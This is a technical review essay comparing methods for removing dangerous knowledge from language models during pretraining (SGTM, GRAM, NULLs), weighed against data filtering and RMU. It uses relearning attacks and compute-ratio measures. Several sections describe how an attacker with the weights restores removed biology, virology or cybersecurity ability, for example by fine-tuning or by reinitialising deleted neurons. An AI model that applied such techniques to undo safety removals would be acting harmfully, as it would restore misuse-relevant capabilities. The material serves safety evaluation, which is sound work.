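More than just size changed, though. The training steps in this table come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from the paper's model dimensions.

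| Model | Training steps | Designated parameters | Share of MLP neurons designated | Share of all parameters in the embedding table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8M | 3,989 | 0.11 million | 12.5% | 83% |
| 18M | 9,204 | 0.25 million | 6.3% | 72% |
| 34M | 17,484 | 0.54 million | 4.2% | 57% |
| 64M | 33,120 | 1.18 million | 3.1% | 40% |

The embedding table is one alternative explanation for the trend. In the smallest model, five-sixths of the parameters were open to Spanish and survived ablation, compared with two-fifths in the largest. If much of the leakage went through the table, leakage would shrink as the table's share of the parameters did, and the trend would level off in models where embeddings are a small part of the total. Repeating the series with the table closed to labeled Spanish would show how much of the trend depends on the table.

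Another possible explanation is capacity. The smallest model may have had too little room for Spanish in its 110,000 designated parameters, a problem the forum essay warned about. In larger models, the number of designated heads and neurons per layer stayed the same, but each was larger and there were more layers, so the number of designated parameters grew more than tenfold.

The most important change is the amount of data. The largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, with the same number of stories per step, so at the same error rate it saw about eight times as much unlabeled Spanish. Since *u* is the denominator, leakage would fall to about an eighth even if *n* had not changed. A fixed amount of leakage early in training, before the designated parameters specialize, would produce this pattern.

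For a developer worried about a dangerous ability, *n* may matter more than the ratio. The data-poisoning comparison supports this, because the number of documents matters there rather than their share of the training set. With 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, *u* is 287 million tokens, and a leakage of 0.02 would be equivalent to 5.7 million tokens of Spanish. That is far less than filtering would let through, but it is about 17,000 more stories than the never-trained reference received.

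## Biology in a Wikipedia model and the speed of relearning

The leakage figures for Spanish come from losses alone, so they don't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Shilov and colleagues ran a relearning attack in their second experiment, which used English Wikipedia with biology as the target. Biology is harder to separate than Spanish because many articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment contain some of it.

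### Two filtered models as references

The model has 254 million parameters in 16 layers, and the dataset has 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers assigned each article its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles contain 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million, and the researchers labeled all of these articles as target data. They labeled a random 10% of the other articles as general data and left the rest unlabeled, so training on any biology in the unlabeled articles could update the whole network.

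In every layer, they designated 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. That is about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model, calculated from the published dimensions. Unlike in the Spanish experiment, labeled target data could not update the embedding table, which removes one way for knowledge to leak outside the designated parameters.

A reference model never trained on biology would require labels for every biological passage in Wikipedia, so the researchers trained two models on filtered data instead. The weak filter removes only the biology articles. The strict filter also removes articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Neither model is quite the right reference, because the weak-filter model was still trained on the biology in medical articles, and the strict-filter model lacks the chemistry and medicine that would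 help any network learn biology.

To make the losses easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues trained four unfiltered models of different sizes and fitted the curve ℓ = *αC*^(−*β*), where ℓ is the loss and *C* is the computation used. The table uses this curve to convert each model's loss into the share of the full unfiltered model's computation that would give the same loss.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
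|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM after ablation | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models score above 100% on general subjects because they trained for the same number of steps, with more of the steps on those subjects. The ablated SGTM model had the highest biology loss of the three. Letting labeled biology update the output matrices of the MLPs and attention heads made the trade-off between biology and general loss worse than with either filter. This supports the earlier concern about leaving those matrices unmasked.

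The designated parameters also held little biology. Before ablation, the SGTM model's biology loss corresponded to only 15% of the unfiltered model's computation, so this configuration mostly kept the network from learning biology. A looser version had 256 designated neurons per layer and let labeled biology update the embeddings and the second matrix of each MLP. Its biology loss corresponded to 70% of the unfiltered model's computation before ablation and 12% after. This version comes closer to letting a developer switch biology knowledge on and off, but the relearning results are for the stricter one.

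### The attack

The researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on a mixture of half biology and half other text. They counted the steps until the biology loss fell to the unfiltered model's level. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens. For comparison, they attacked an unfiltered model treated with RMU, which scrambles a network's activity on target text.

| Model | Steps to the unfiltered model's biology loss | Biology tokens | Fraction of the strict-filter figure |
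|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 0.93 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |
| SGTM after ablation | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |

The RMU model recovered after training on the equivalent of a tenth of the biology in the training set, while the SGTM model needed two-thirds. If SGTM had only cut the connection between stored biology and the output, we would expect the two figures to be much closer. This is the best evidence so far that masking gradients during pretraining does more than suppress the target knowledge.

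It is much weaker evidence about how SGTM compares with filtering. The step counts are all multiples of 25, which suggests that the researchers measured the loss every 25 steps. If so, the weak filter and SGTM differ by only one measurement interval.

The two filters also differ by just 25 steps, although the strict one removed three more subjects, so the biology hidden in articles on those subjects evidently has little effect on this score. Absorption is supposed to keep that biology out of the remaining parameters. Even if it worked perfectly, the benefit could hardly have shown up in this attack.

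### Matching the models on general ability

The SGTM model had a higher loss on general subjects than either filtered model, and a weaker network may relearn more slowly just because it is weaker. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on undertrained filtered models. They stopped the weak-filter model at step 8,500 and the strict-filter model at step 8,000 of the full 9,689. At those steps, both models had a slightly higher loss on general subjects than the finished SGTM model.

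In this comparison, the SGTM model reached the threshold in about as many steps as the weak-filter model. Its 25-step lead in the main experiment may therefore have come from its weaker general ability. The control isn't perfect, because a model stopped early has also trained on less of the biology in unlabeled articles, which could slow its relearning a little. Still, the simplest interpretation is that using the biology labels to mask gradients gave about the same resistance to this attack as using them to delete articles.

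During relearning, the SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first than the weak-filter model's, then followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues infer that some of the biology had been removed only superficially, but that the slow recovery afterwards reflects deeper removal. The SGTM model started with the higher biology loss, and the fast initial drop erased roughly that difference. Much of the difference between 1% and 5% in the table of losses may therefore reflect knowledge that was suppressed rather than removed.

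Some of the early drop could also have occurred because the half of the fine-tuning text that was not about biology repaired general damage from ablation. Fine-tuning can also quickly raise the scores of biological words as a group, an adjustment that calibration is meant to discount. Running the same attack on general text alone would show how much of the drop comes from repair.

### Three ways to score relearning

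Because the curves have different shapes, the ranking of the models depends on how a researcher scores them. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, studied the closely related problem of judging which of two representations makes a task easier to learn. They plot the loss against the number of training examples. One kind of score counts the examples needed to reach a chosen loss, which is a horizontal slice through the plot. Another measures the loss after a fixed number of examples, which is a vertical slice. A third uses the area under the curve.

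They give an example in which the vertical slice is misleading. The task is to decide whether a hidden subset of 100 binary digits has an odd or even sum. One representation supplies the answer directly but is wrong 10% of the time, so a learner gets 90% accuracy at once and never improves. The other supplies the raw digits. A learner can do little with them at first, but after somewhat more than 100 examples it can work out the subset and answer perfectly. The noisy answer therefore scores better than the raw digits in a test with 20 examples but worse in one with 200.

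The same thing can happen with relearning. The table shows invented biology losses for two ablated networks, C and D, during fine-tuning.

| Network | 0 steps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| D | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

After 50 steps, C has the lower loss and looks easier to restore. C takes 400 steps to reach a threshold of 2.0 nats and D takes 300, so by that measure C looks harder to restore. The area between each curve and the threshold is about 148 for C and 158 for D, so D again looks slightly harder to restore.

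**Steps to a threshold.** Whitney and colleagues prefer this kind of score because it requires defining success in advance. For relearning, it estimates how many steps a full recovery takes. But it doesn't measure progress along the way, and a network can regain most of an ability long before it reaches the threshold. C, for example, regains 1.0 of its 1.6 nats in the first eighth of the attack.

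**Loss after a fixed number of examples** is a suitable measure when the attacker has little data, and it takes little compute. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) trains an unlearned model and a never-trained reference on the same examples and schedule, then compares how much each one's score has changed. In a similar comparison, *OpenUnlearning* (2025) found that many unlearned models recovered faster than the reference. Xiao and colleagues point out that the change can mislead when the models start at different levels, so they attacked every saved checkpoint and compared those with nearly equal accuracy before the attack.

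**The whole curve.** Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. They argue that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples needed do not cleanly separate the two cases. Their measure is

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's loss on new examples. It estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed from the training data. If an ability is already stored, a few examples may be enough to bring it out, and the total stays small.

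But the total includes everything the model had to learn, not just the ability being tested. Donoway and colleagues describe a task in which the model quickly lowers its loss by learning the format of the answers, and only later learns how to answer. They recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer. In the invented example, the first 50 steps contribute 55 of C's total area of 148, so if C's high starting loss is superficial, the area overstates how much C had to relearn.

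The Wikipedia curves show a reversal of this kind. In the matched comparison, the SGTM model had a higher biology loss than the strict-filter model for about the first 100 steps, but not afterward. SGTM would have looked more resistant in an evaluation that stopped at 50 steps, but less resistant in one that measured how far the loss fell over the first 100, because its loss started higher and was no longer higher by the end.

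These scores are weak evidence about few-shot relearning in this model, because even the first step used 260,000 biology tokens. Roland and colleagues' limited adversary has about half a million tokens and would have stopped after two steps. To test an attacker with 50 articles, researchers would need much smaller steps and measurements from the beginning of the curve, where the SGTM model's rapid drop is most worrying.

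### Whether a few tokens explain the high loss

A high average loss after ablation can come from a few tokens with extreme losses. If 90% of tokens have a loss of 2 nats and 10% have a loss of 12, the average is 3 nats, the same as if every token had a loss of 3.

Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss of every token in the biology test set after calibration. Compared with the filtered models, the SGTM model had more tokens with moderately high losses and no long tail of extreme ones, so its high average does not come from a few tokens that ablation made nearly impossible to predict.

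The check rules out one artifact, but like any test of outputs, it can't distinguish removal from suppression. Calibration also removes some of the extreme losses before the plot begins, so the plot can't show how common they were right after ablation.

A rise in loss across all words could mean that the model is weaker in general, rather than that it has lost its knowledge of biology. In a sentence about how beetles breathe, only a few words depend on knowing biology. Losing that knowledge should raise the loss sharply on words such as "spiracles" and hardly at all on "the", while a generally weaker model would do somewhat worse on both. Reporting the loss separately for technical terms and ordinary words would help to distinguish the two cases.

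### What the attack leaves untested

The paper lists the settings for pretraining and for RMU, but not the learning rate of the attack. The learning rate can change which method looks best. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), researchers retrained image classifiers on the target data for one pass at three learning rates. At the lowest rate, a classifier treated with a method called NG regained 8.6 points of accuracy, and one treated with a modified version of NG regained 8.5. At the highest rate, twice the lowest, they regained 12.8 and 13.0 points. The order of the two methods reversed, though the differences between them were tiny.

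It is safer to report the largest recovery over several learning rates, as Lee and colleagues and *Erase or Hide?* (2025) do. Each model should get its own search, because the rate that restores an RMU model fastest may be a poor choice for one with deleted neurons. The 350 steps for SGTM are an upper limit on what the best attacker would need.

#### Retraining the deleted neurons

Fine-tuning "all parameters" probably left the deleted ones at zero. Suppose *W*₁ᵈ and *W*₂ᵈ are the incoming and outgoing weights of the deleted neurons, *x* is the input to the layer and *y* is its output. Leaving out a constant factor for each neuron, the gradients are

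∂*L*/∂*W*₂ᵈ = (∂*L*/∂*y*)(*h*ᵈ)ᵀ

∂*L*/∂*W*₁ᵈ ∝ (*W*₂ᵈ)ᵀ(∂*L*/∂*y*)*x*ᵀ

The first gradient is zero because the neurons' activity *h*ᵈ is zero when their incoming weights are zero. The second is zero because *W*₂ᵈ is zero. Neither set of weights can learn while the other is zero, and the same is true of a deleted attention head. SGTM relies on this during pretraining to prevent labeled general text from updating the designated parameters.

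An attacker with the weights can get around this by filling the deleted positions with small random numbers. This would probably make little difference here, because the deleted parameters are only 1.7% of the model and the filtered models relearned at about the same speed with all their neurons available. It could matter more for a design that deletes a larger share of the network.

#### Larger models and real tasks

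Later work on this setup has not yet replicated the relearning result. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of the same size on the same task but did not delete the biology parameters or run the attack. Shilov and colleagues themselves repeated the loss comparison with military topics as the target and got similar results.

Their models were also too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ablated model would fail at a real biological task. A model may have low loss on biological prose and still be unable to plan an experiment. Roland and colleagues later tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic notes that those tests also measured next-token prediction.

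*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) shows how much the reference can change with scale. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The smaller models were too weak for multiple-choice questions to show whether filtering worked. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams.

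Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. When Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens, the largest model's loss on medical text matched that of an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, it matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. A localization method that matches a document filter at 254 million parameters could therefore fall well short of the best filter in a larger model. Filtering individual tokens would also be a better reference for the Wikipedia experiment, because it could remove the biology from medical articles and leave the rest.

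*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports how large models' scores on WMDP's biology questions changed after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning on data that excluded the life sciences. With RMU, the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to its original 83.2%. With removable experts, it rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. Another model with removable experts, Intern-S2, rose much more than Qwen3.5 did with them, from 29.6% to 55.0%.

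The researchers tested the two methods differently. They fine-tuned the RMU model unchanged, but for the other model they reattached the removable experts before fine-tuning, so that the experts could absorb updates related to biology, and deleted them again afterward. This procedure is sensible for a developer, but an attacker who downloads the public version has no such experts to reattach, so fine-tuning would act directly on the remaining parameters.

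## Four dual-use fields in separate modules, tested from 50M to 5B parameters

Shilov and colleagues removed one subject at a time from a model with 254 million parameters. Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters and four removable fields. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small block of neurons for each field to the MLP in every layer. After deleting fields, they ran a relearning attack on the models.

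The fields are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for a specialized or proprietary codebase. The main model has 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of general data (educational web text, code in other languages and scientific papers). Each field supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers had the same format as the papers from the fields, so a model could not improve at virology just by learning how papers are laid out.

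### One module per field

In each layer of the 800M model, the core MLP has 6,400 neurons and each module has 640. Their outputs add up:

*y* = *E*₁(*x*) + Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *x* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core MLP, the other *E*ᵢ are the modules, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The modules contain the designated parameters, about 49 million for each field. Everything else, including the attention heads and embeddings, belongs to the core, which remains after ablation.

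The core and a field's module together predict text from that field. The module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only with a set probability (0.5 in the 800M model). On general text, the core always learns, and with probability 0.2 a randomly chosen module also runs and learns.

Running modules on general text during training makes the core less sensitive to whether they are on. In a small model trained on children's stories, switching on modules that had never trained on general text made the model's predictions on that text worse. When at least one module was always on during training, the core came to depend on the modules and did badly without them.

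### Loss as a share of a training run

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline of the same size trained on all the data. They measure the baseline's loss on each field about 100 times during training and fit the curve

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

where *s* is the number of training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are constants. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline would reach any given loss ℓ:

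*L*⁻¹(ℓ) = (*A*/ℓ)^(1/*α*) − *s*₀

The compute ratio divides this number for the tested model by the same number for the finished baseline:

CR = *L*⁻¹(ℓ of the model) / *L*⁻¹(ℓ of the baseline)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* = 10, *α* = 0.1 and *s*₀ = 0, and that the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. It finishes with a loss of 3.71 nats. If an ablated model has a loss of 3.95, the baseline reached that loss after about 10,800 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.54. The second half of training lowers the baseline's loss by only about a quarter of a nat.

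Roland and colleagues describe a compute ratio of 0 on removed fields as ideal, but the 800M models trained on filtered data averaged 0.53 on fields they had never trained on. A ratio of 0.54 after ablation is therefore close to that of a filtered model, even though it is far from 0. The leakage measure for Spanish uses the filtered model as its baseline, whereas the compute ratio uses the fully trained model, so the compute ratio should be read alongside the filtered model's score.

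### The 800M models before and after the attack

The attack fine-tunes each model on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens from each removed field, about 0.5 million tokens or 1.3% of the field's training text at this size. Fine-tuning makes up to 200 passes over this text, and the researchers keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text. Choosing the best checkpoint favors the attacker, but the attack uses a single learning rate, a quarter of the peak rate in pretraining. Trying several rates might have recovered more.

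Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, MaxEnt and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on target text. LoRA fine-tunes a network by replacing a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices with few parameters. For the LoRA comparison, the researchers trained a base model on general data only, froze it, and then trained one adapter per field, each with as many parameters as a GRAM module.

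LoRA is a useful baseline because its localization is guaranteed when the labels are correct. Only the adapters are trained on the fields, so deleting the adapters leaves a network that was never trained on those fields. It is unclear how well the adapters learn their fields.

The table gives the compute ratios Roland and colleagues published for the 800M models. The ratios are averages over five configurations, one with every field removed and four that each keep one field.

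| Method | General data | Kept fields | Removed fields, before attack | Removed fields, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

MaxEnt had the lowest score before the attack and by far the highest after it, so it had mostly suppressed the knowledge. An evaluation without the attack would have ranked it first.

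GRAM is much closer to filtering, but the attack recovered more from the GRAM model than from the filtered one. GRAM's ratio rose by 0.087, compared with 0.048 for filtering and 0.046 for LoRA. The 90% confidence intervals for GRAM and filtering after the attack don't overlap, although each is based on only three training runs. Anthropic describes GRAM as resisting the attack about as well as filtering, which slightly overstates GRAM's resistance. The core seems to have kept a small amount of field knowledge that fine-tuning could bring out.

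The close match before the attack could also hide some leakage. GRAM scored lower than filtering on general data, so its scores on removed fields may partly reflect a weaker network. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues did not match the models on general ability.

GRAM's lead over filtering on kept fields is probably weak evidence about the modules. Each update to the filtered and GRAM models used only one kind of text, while the baseline's updates mixed several kinds. In a test at 200 million parameters, switching the baseline to unmixed updates cut its score on the kept field from 1.00 to 0.76. The 800M GRAM model made up for this by training on Lisp four times as often as in the original mixture and on the other fields three times as often. Mixing made little difference to removal, where GRAM scored 0.70 without it and 0.69 with it.

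#### Large differences between fields

The averages combine very different fields. With only the virology module on, the removed fields scored as follows.

| Removed field | GRAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.601 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.723 |

A model evidently learns very little Lisp from general data but most of what it needs to predict cybersecurity papers. Since the LoRA base model never trained on these fields, its scores serve as the reference. GRAM scores slightly above it on nuclear physics and cybersecurity and slightly below it on Lisp, so the differences partly cancel in the average. The gap on nuclear physics is larger than the confidence intervals, which suggests a small leak, though GRAM's slightly better score on general data may explain some of the gap.

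#### Several modules at once

The clearest difference between GRAM and LoRA appeared when the researchers switched on all four modules or adapters, a combination neither method had used in training. On virology, GRAM fell from 0.985 to 0.948 and LoRA from 0.951 to 0.780. On general data, GRAM fell from 0.960 to 0.902 and LoRA from 0.948 to 0.761. GRAM's modules therefore combine well, with some loss of general performance. Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for the difference.

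The results seem to depend on the training procedure and hardly at all on the kind of module. The researchers tested this in models with 100 million parameters by training GRAM with LoRA adapters as its modules, and by fine-tuning small MLPs onto a frozen base model.

Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 2 billion parameters in an earlier version, and reported in its abstract that their method preserved abilities better than LoRA. In the later results, LoRA did about as well as GRAM when one field was on and the labels were complete.

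### How isolation can hold when the core also learns

In Anthropic's simplified description, the general-purpose weights (the core) are frozen while the model learns from a field's text. In the 800M model, they were frozen for only about half of those updates. Virology, like most of the fields, appeared three times as often as in the original mixture, so the core trained on about 1.5 times as much virology text as the baseline did, counting repeats. Keeping target data away from the core therefore can't explain why the core scored so close to a filtered model.

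Absorption must explain much of the result, because the module runs during all of those updates. But as with Spanish, the core might also store some knowledge that it uses only when the module is on. The larger rise under attack suggests that this happened to some extent.

In the 26-million-parameter story model, Roland and colleagues varied the probability that the core learned from target data. The targets were four story topics, including alien encounters. The attack on this model used 128 stories per topic. The table shows the compute ratios.

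| Training | General data | Kept topics | Removed topics, before attack | Removed topics, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, core never learns from target data | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, probability 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, core always learns from target data | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

When the core always learned from target data, the removed topics recovered almost completely, so freezing the core some of the time is necessary. When the core never learned from target data, GRAM scored below filtering on the removed topics but was also worse on everything else, apparently because the core learns things from target data that are useful for all stories.

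A probability of 0.3 gives nearly the same scores as filtering, both before and after the attack. However, a developer can set the score for removed topics anywhere between 0.69 and 0.89 by choosing this probability. The match with the filtered model could therefore come from some leakage offsetting a slightly weaker core, even if the two networks store different things. Probes could help distinguish these cases, but Roland and colleagues did not use them.

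### Switching a module on gradually

In another test on the 800M model, the researchers multiplied one module's output by a weight *t* and raised it from 0 to 1 with the other modules off:

*y* = core(*x*) + *t* · module(*x*)

As *t* increased, the compute ratio on the module's own field rose steadily from its ablated level to about 1, reaching 0.98 for virology. The ratio on general data stayed flat. In the 2024 virology experiment, by contrast, deleting the chosen neurons hurt performance on general text more than on virology.

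This supports the first part of the localization claim, that the module controls the ability. It doesn't test the second part, because a module that only unlocked virology knowledge stored in the core could produce the same curve. LoRA adapters, whose base model has no field knowledge beyond what it learned from general data, produced a similar curve, so the curve is not enough to distinguish the two arrangements.

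In three sentences chosen to illustrate the effect, removing a field raised the loss mainly on specialized terms, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence on nuclear physics, and hardly at all on ordinary words. This is evidence against general damage. But MaxEnt produced the same pattern, and the attack had shown that MaxEnt mostly suppressed knowledge instead of removing it, so the pattern isn't evidence of removal.

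### The trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion. Their blog post describes the results for removed abilities as a growing gap on virology, but every model in this series kept virology; the removed fields were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The second column gives the attack text as a share of each field's training text, calculated from the paper's dataset sizes.

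| Model | Attack text | Filtering, before attack | Filtering, after attack | GRAM, before attack | GRAM, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 22% | 0.665 | 1.051 | 0.704 | 1.089 |
| 100M | 10% | 0.581 | 0.945 | 0.599 | 0.987 |
| 200M | 5% | 0.540 | 0.787 | 0.567 | 0.843 |
| 400M | 2.6% | 0.500 | 0.661 | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| 800M | 1.3% | 0.491 | 0.579 | 0.494 | 0.613 |
| 2B | 0.5% | 0.427 | 0.474 | 0.434 | 0.502 |
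| 5B | 0.2% | 0.419 | 0.449 | 0.420 | 0.448 |

The difference between GRAM and filtering is the most relevant result for localization. Before the attack, it shrank from 0.039 at 50M parameters to 0.001 at 5B, and after the attack it disappeared at 5B. On this measure, the ablated 5B model is indistinguishable from one that never trained on the removed fields. But the 2B and 5B results each come from a single training run, so their variation across random seeds is unknown.

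The 5B run also differed from the smaller ones because Roland and colleagues switched to updates that mixed different kinds of text but forgot to reduce how often the fields appeared. The virology score then jumped to 1.506, which they treat as an anomaly. The switch had little effect on removed fields at 200M, so the 5B results for removed fields are probably sound, but confirming this would take another run.

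Both methods fell further behind the baseline as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on a field mostly by learning general English, which they can also learn from general data. Larger models learn more that is specific to the field, so they lose more when text from that field is missing.

#### What a fixed attack can show about size

The scores after the attack fell much faster than those before it, but much of that decline comes from the experiment's design, because the attack always used 0.5 million tokens while each field's training text grew about a hundredfold. At 50M, the attacker had more than a fifth of the field's training text and could repeat it 200 times, which was enough to take even the filtered model past the baseline. At 5B, the attacker had only about 1/500 of it. Roland and colleagues expect a fixed attack budget to have this effect.

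An attacker who has only a few hundred documents does fall further behind the full model as models grow. The results don't establish Anthropic's stronger claim that bypassing the protection is relatively more difficult and expensive at larger sizes, because a fixed-budget attack doesn't measure what full recovery would require.

In their medical experiments, Rathi and Radford did measure the compute needed for such an attack. For each model, they chose the learning rate that reached the unfiltered model's loss in the fewest steps. As a share of pretraining compute, the attack shrank as the models grew, even for filtered models, and it shrank faster for models treated with RMU. At the largest size, the model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, while the model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many.

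Their results concern a different subject and did not include GRAM, so they don't contradict the GRAM figures. They show that robustness can appear to rise or fall with model size, depending on whether the researcher fixes the amount of data the attacker has or the level of recovery. Running the GRAM attack with 1.3% of each field's text at every model size would help separate the two effects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also studied fine-tuning attacks on filtered models, including attacks much larger than this one.

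#### Larger models are still better at what they lost

Roland and colleagues state that larger models are still better at the removed abilities in absolute terms, even though their compute ratios fall. Each ratio compares a model with a baseline of its own size, and the baselines also improve with size.

An ablated 5B model with a ratio of 0.42 is probably much better at predicting cybersecurity papers than a 50M model trained on everything. At 42% of its training, the 5B baseline had seen roughly 42 billion general tokens and 100 million tokens from each field. The 50M baseline saw about 1 billion general tokens and 2.4 million from each field in its whole run. For a developer worried about misuse, the ablated model's absolute performance matters more than its distance from the baseline, and filtering would not lower that performance.

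### When half the labels are missing

The results so far assume correct labels. Roland and colleagues also trained 400M models after hiding the labels of half the data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabeled half as general data. For GRAM, they ran and updated the core and all four modules on that half. To make this work well, they had to shrink each module to 1.25% of the baseline's MLP width and the core to 95%.

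The project page gives compute ratios both before and after the attack, with all four fields removed.

| Method | General data | Removed fields, before attack | Removed fields, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| Filtering | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| LoRA | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.857 |

GRAM removed far more than the other methods. This is consistent with absorption, but Roland and colleagues have not tested that explanation directly. The attack then cut GRAM's lead over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09. At first sight, this suggests that most of the lead came from suppression.

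The size series suggests a different explanation. The attack raised the 400M model filtered with complete labels from 0.500 to 0.661, a gain of 0.161, although that model had no stored knowledge of the fields to recover. GRAM gained almost the same amount, 0.160, with half the labels, so the attack probably taught both models new material. The half-labeled filtered model gained nothing because it had already trained on about 10 million unlabeled tokens from each field, and another half million added little.

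The comparison is rough, since the size series removed three fields and this experiment removed four. It still suggests that GRAM's advantage with missing labels comes mostly from real removal, and that its core holds somewhat more field knowledge than perfect filtering would leave. An attack with more data would narrow the advantage further, because any model can eventually learn the fields.

The researchers hid the labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a virology protocol written in informal language, and a module trained on typical papers may not absorb them. Roland and colleagues leave errors that depend on the data to future work.

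### Entangled fields, later training and rederived knowledge

Some dangerous abilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them. Cybersecurity is a mild example, since the LoRA base model reached 72% of the baseline's training on the cybersecurity papers without ever training on them. A model can pass a localization test here without being safe, because the test compares it with a reference that is itself quite capable. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, so they don't know how much practical ability the 72% represents.

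The experiments did not cover turning a pretrained GRAM model into an assistant through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. This later training could strengthen or erode the separation. For example, if the tuning data included virology questions and training updated every parameter, the core could learn virology from them.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models, filtered and unfiltered, to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. When individual medical tokens were removed from the pretraining data, the model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. When whole documents were removed, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. GRAM assigns whole datasets to modules, so an ablated GRAM model might have the same difficulty.

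Another objection, discussed in the comments on the forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, is that a capable model might rederive the missing knowledge or learn it from documents in its prompt. The reply there is that filtering has the same weakness and is still useful. Someone who wants a model to work out a dangerous procedure from virology papers would have to supply a lot of text, and a company running the model on its own servers could monitor that text and intervene.

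This reply is reasonable for models that a company keeps private. It helps less once a company publishes the parameters, because nobody can then monitor the prompts. It also doesn't cover a model that works out the missing facts from general biology, without any suspicious documents. No localization test in this work measures that ability, since a never-trained reference of the same size might have it too.

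## Millions of documents in sparse sets of neurons

GRAM gives each field its own block of neurons, which is practical for four fields. But a developer may have to remove any one of millions of documents because of a copyright claim or a privacy request, and can't give each document its own block. With 100 neurons per layer for each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles, every layer would need 600 million neurons.

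*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) proposed letting documents share neurons in different combinations. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) developed this into NULLs, models from which a developer can remove one source at a time. A source can be a single article, everything from one publisher, or a cluster of documents on one topic.

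### A different set of neurons for each source

NULLs divides the neurons of every MLP into a shared group, which is always active, and a pool of sinks. The source's identifier, such as an article's title, seeds a pseudo-random number generator that picks the sinks for that source. The same seed always gives the same set, so the model doesn't have to store a list. In simplified form, the change to an ordinary MLP is one line:

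```
h = activation(x)
h = h * mask(source_id)
y = project(h)
```

The mask is 1 for the shared neurons and the source's own sinks, and 0 for all other sinks. A sink with a mask of 0 contributes nothing to the prediction, so it gets no gradient. The shared neurons, attention heads and embeddings all train on every document. SGTM, by contrast, prevents labeled target data from updating parameters not set aside for that data.

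The Wikipedia model has 1 billion parameters and was trained for seven passes over the articles. Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and 100 of the sinks are active for any one article. That allows about 10²³² different sets of active sinks.

Each of one article's sinks has a 100 in 8,000 chance of also belonging to another article's set, so the expected overlap between two articles is

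100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 neurons

About 28% of article pairs have no sinks in common. But each sink is active for one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles in total, so only the combination of neurons is unique to an article.

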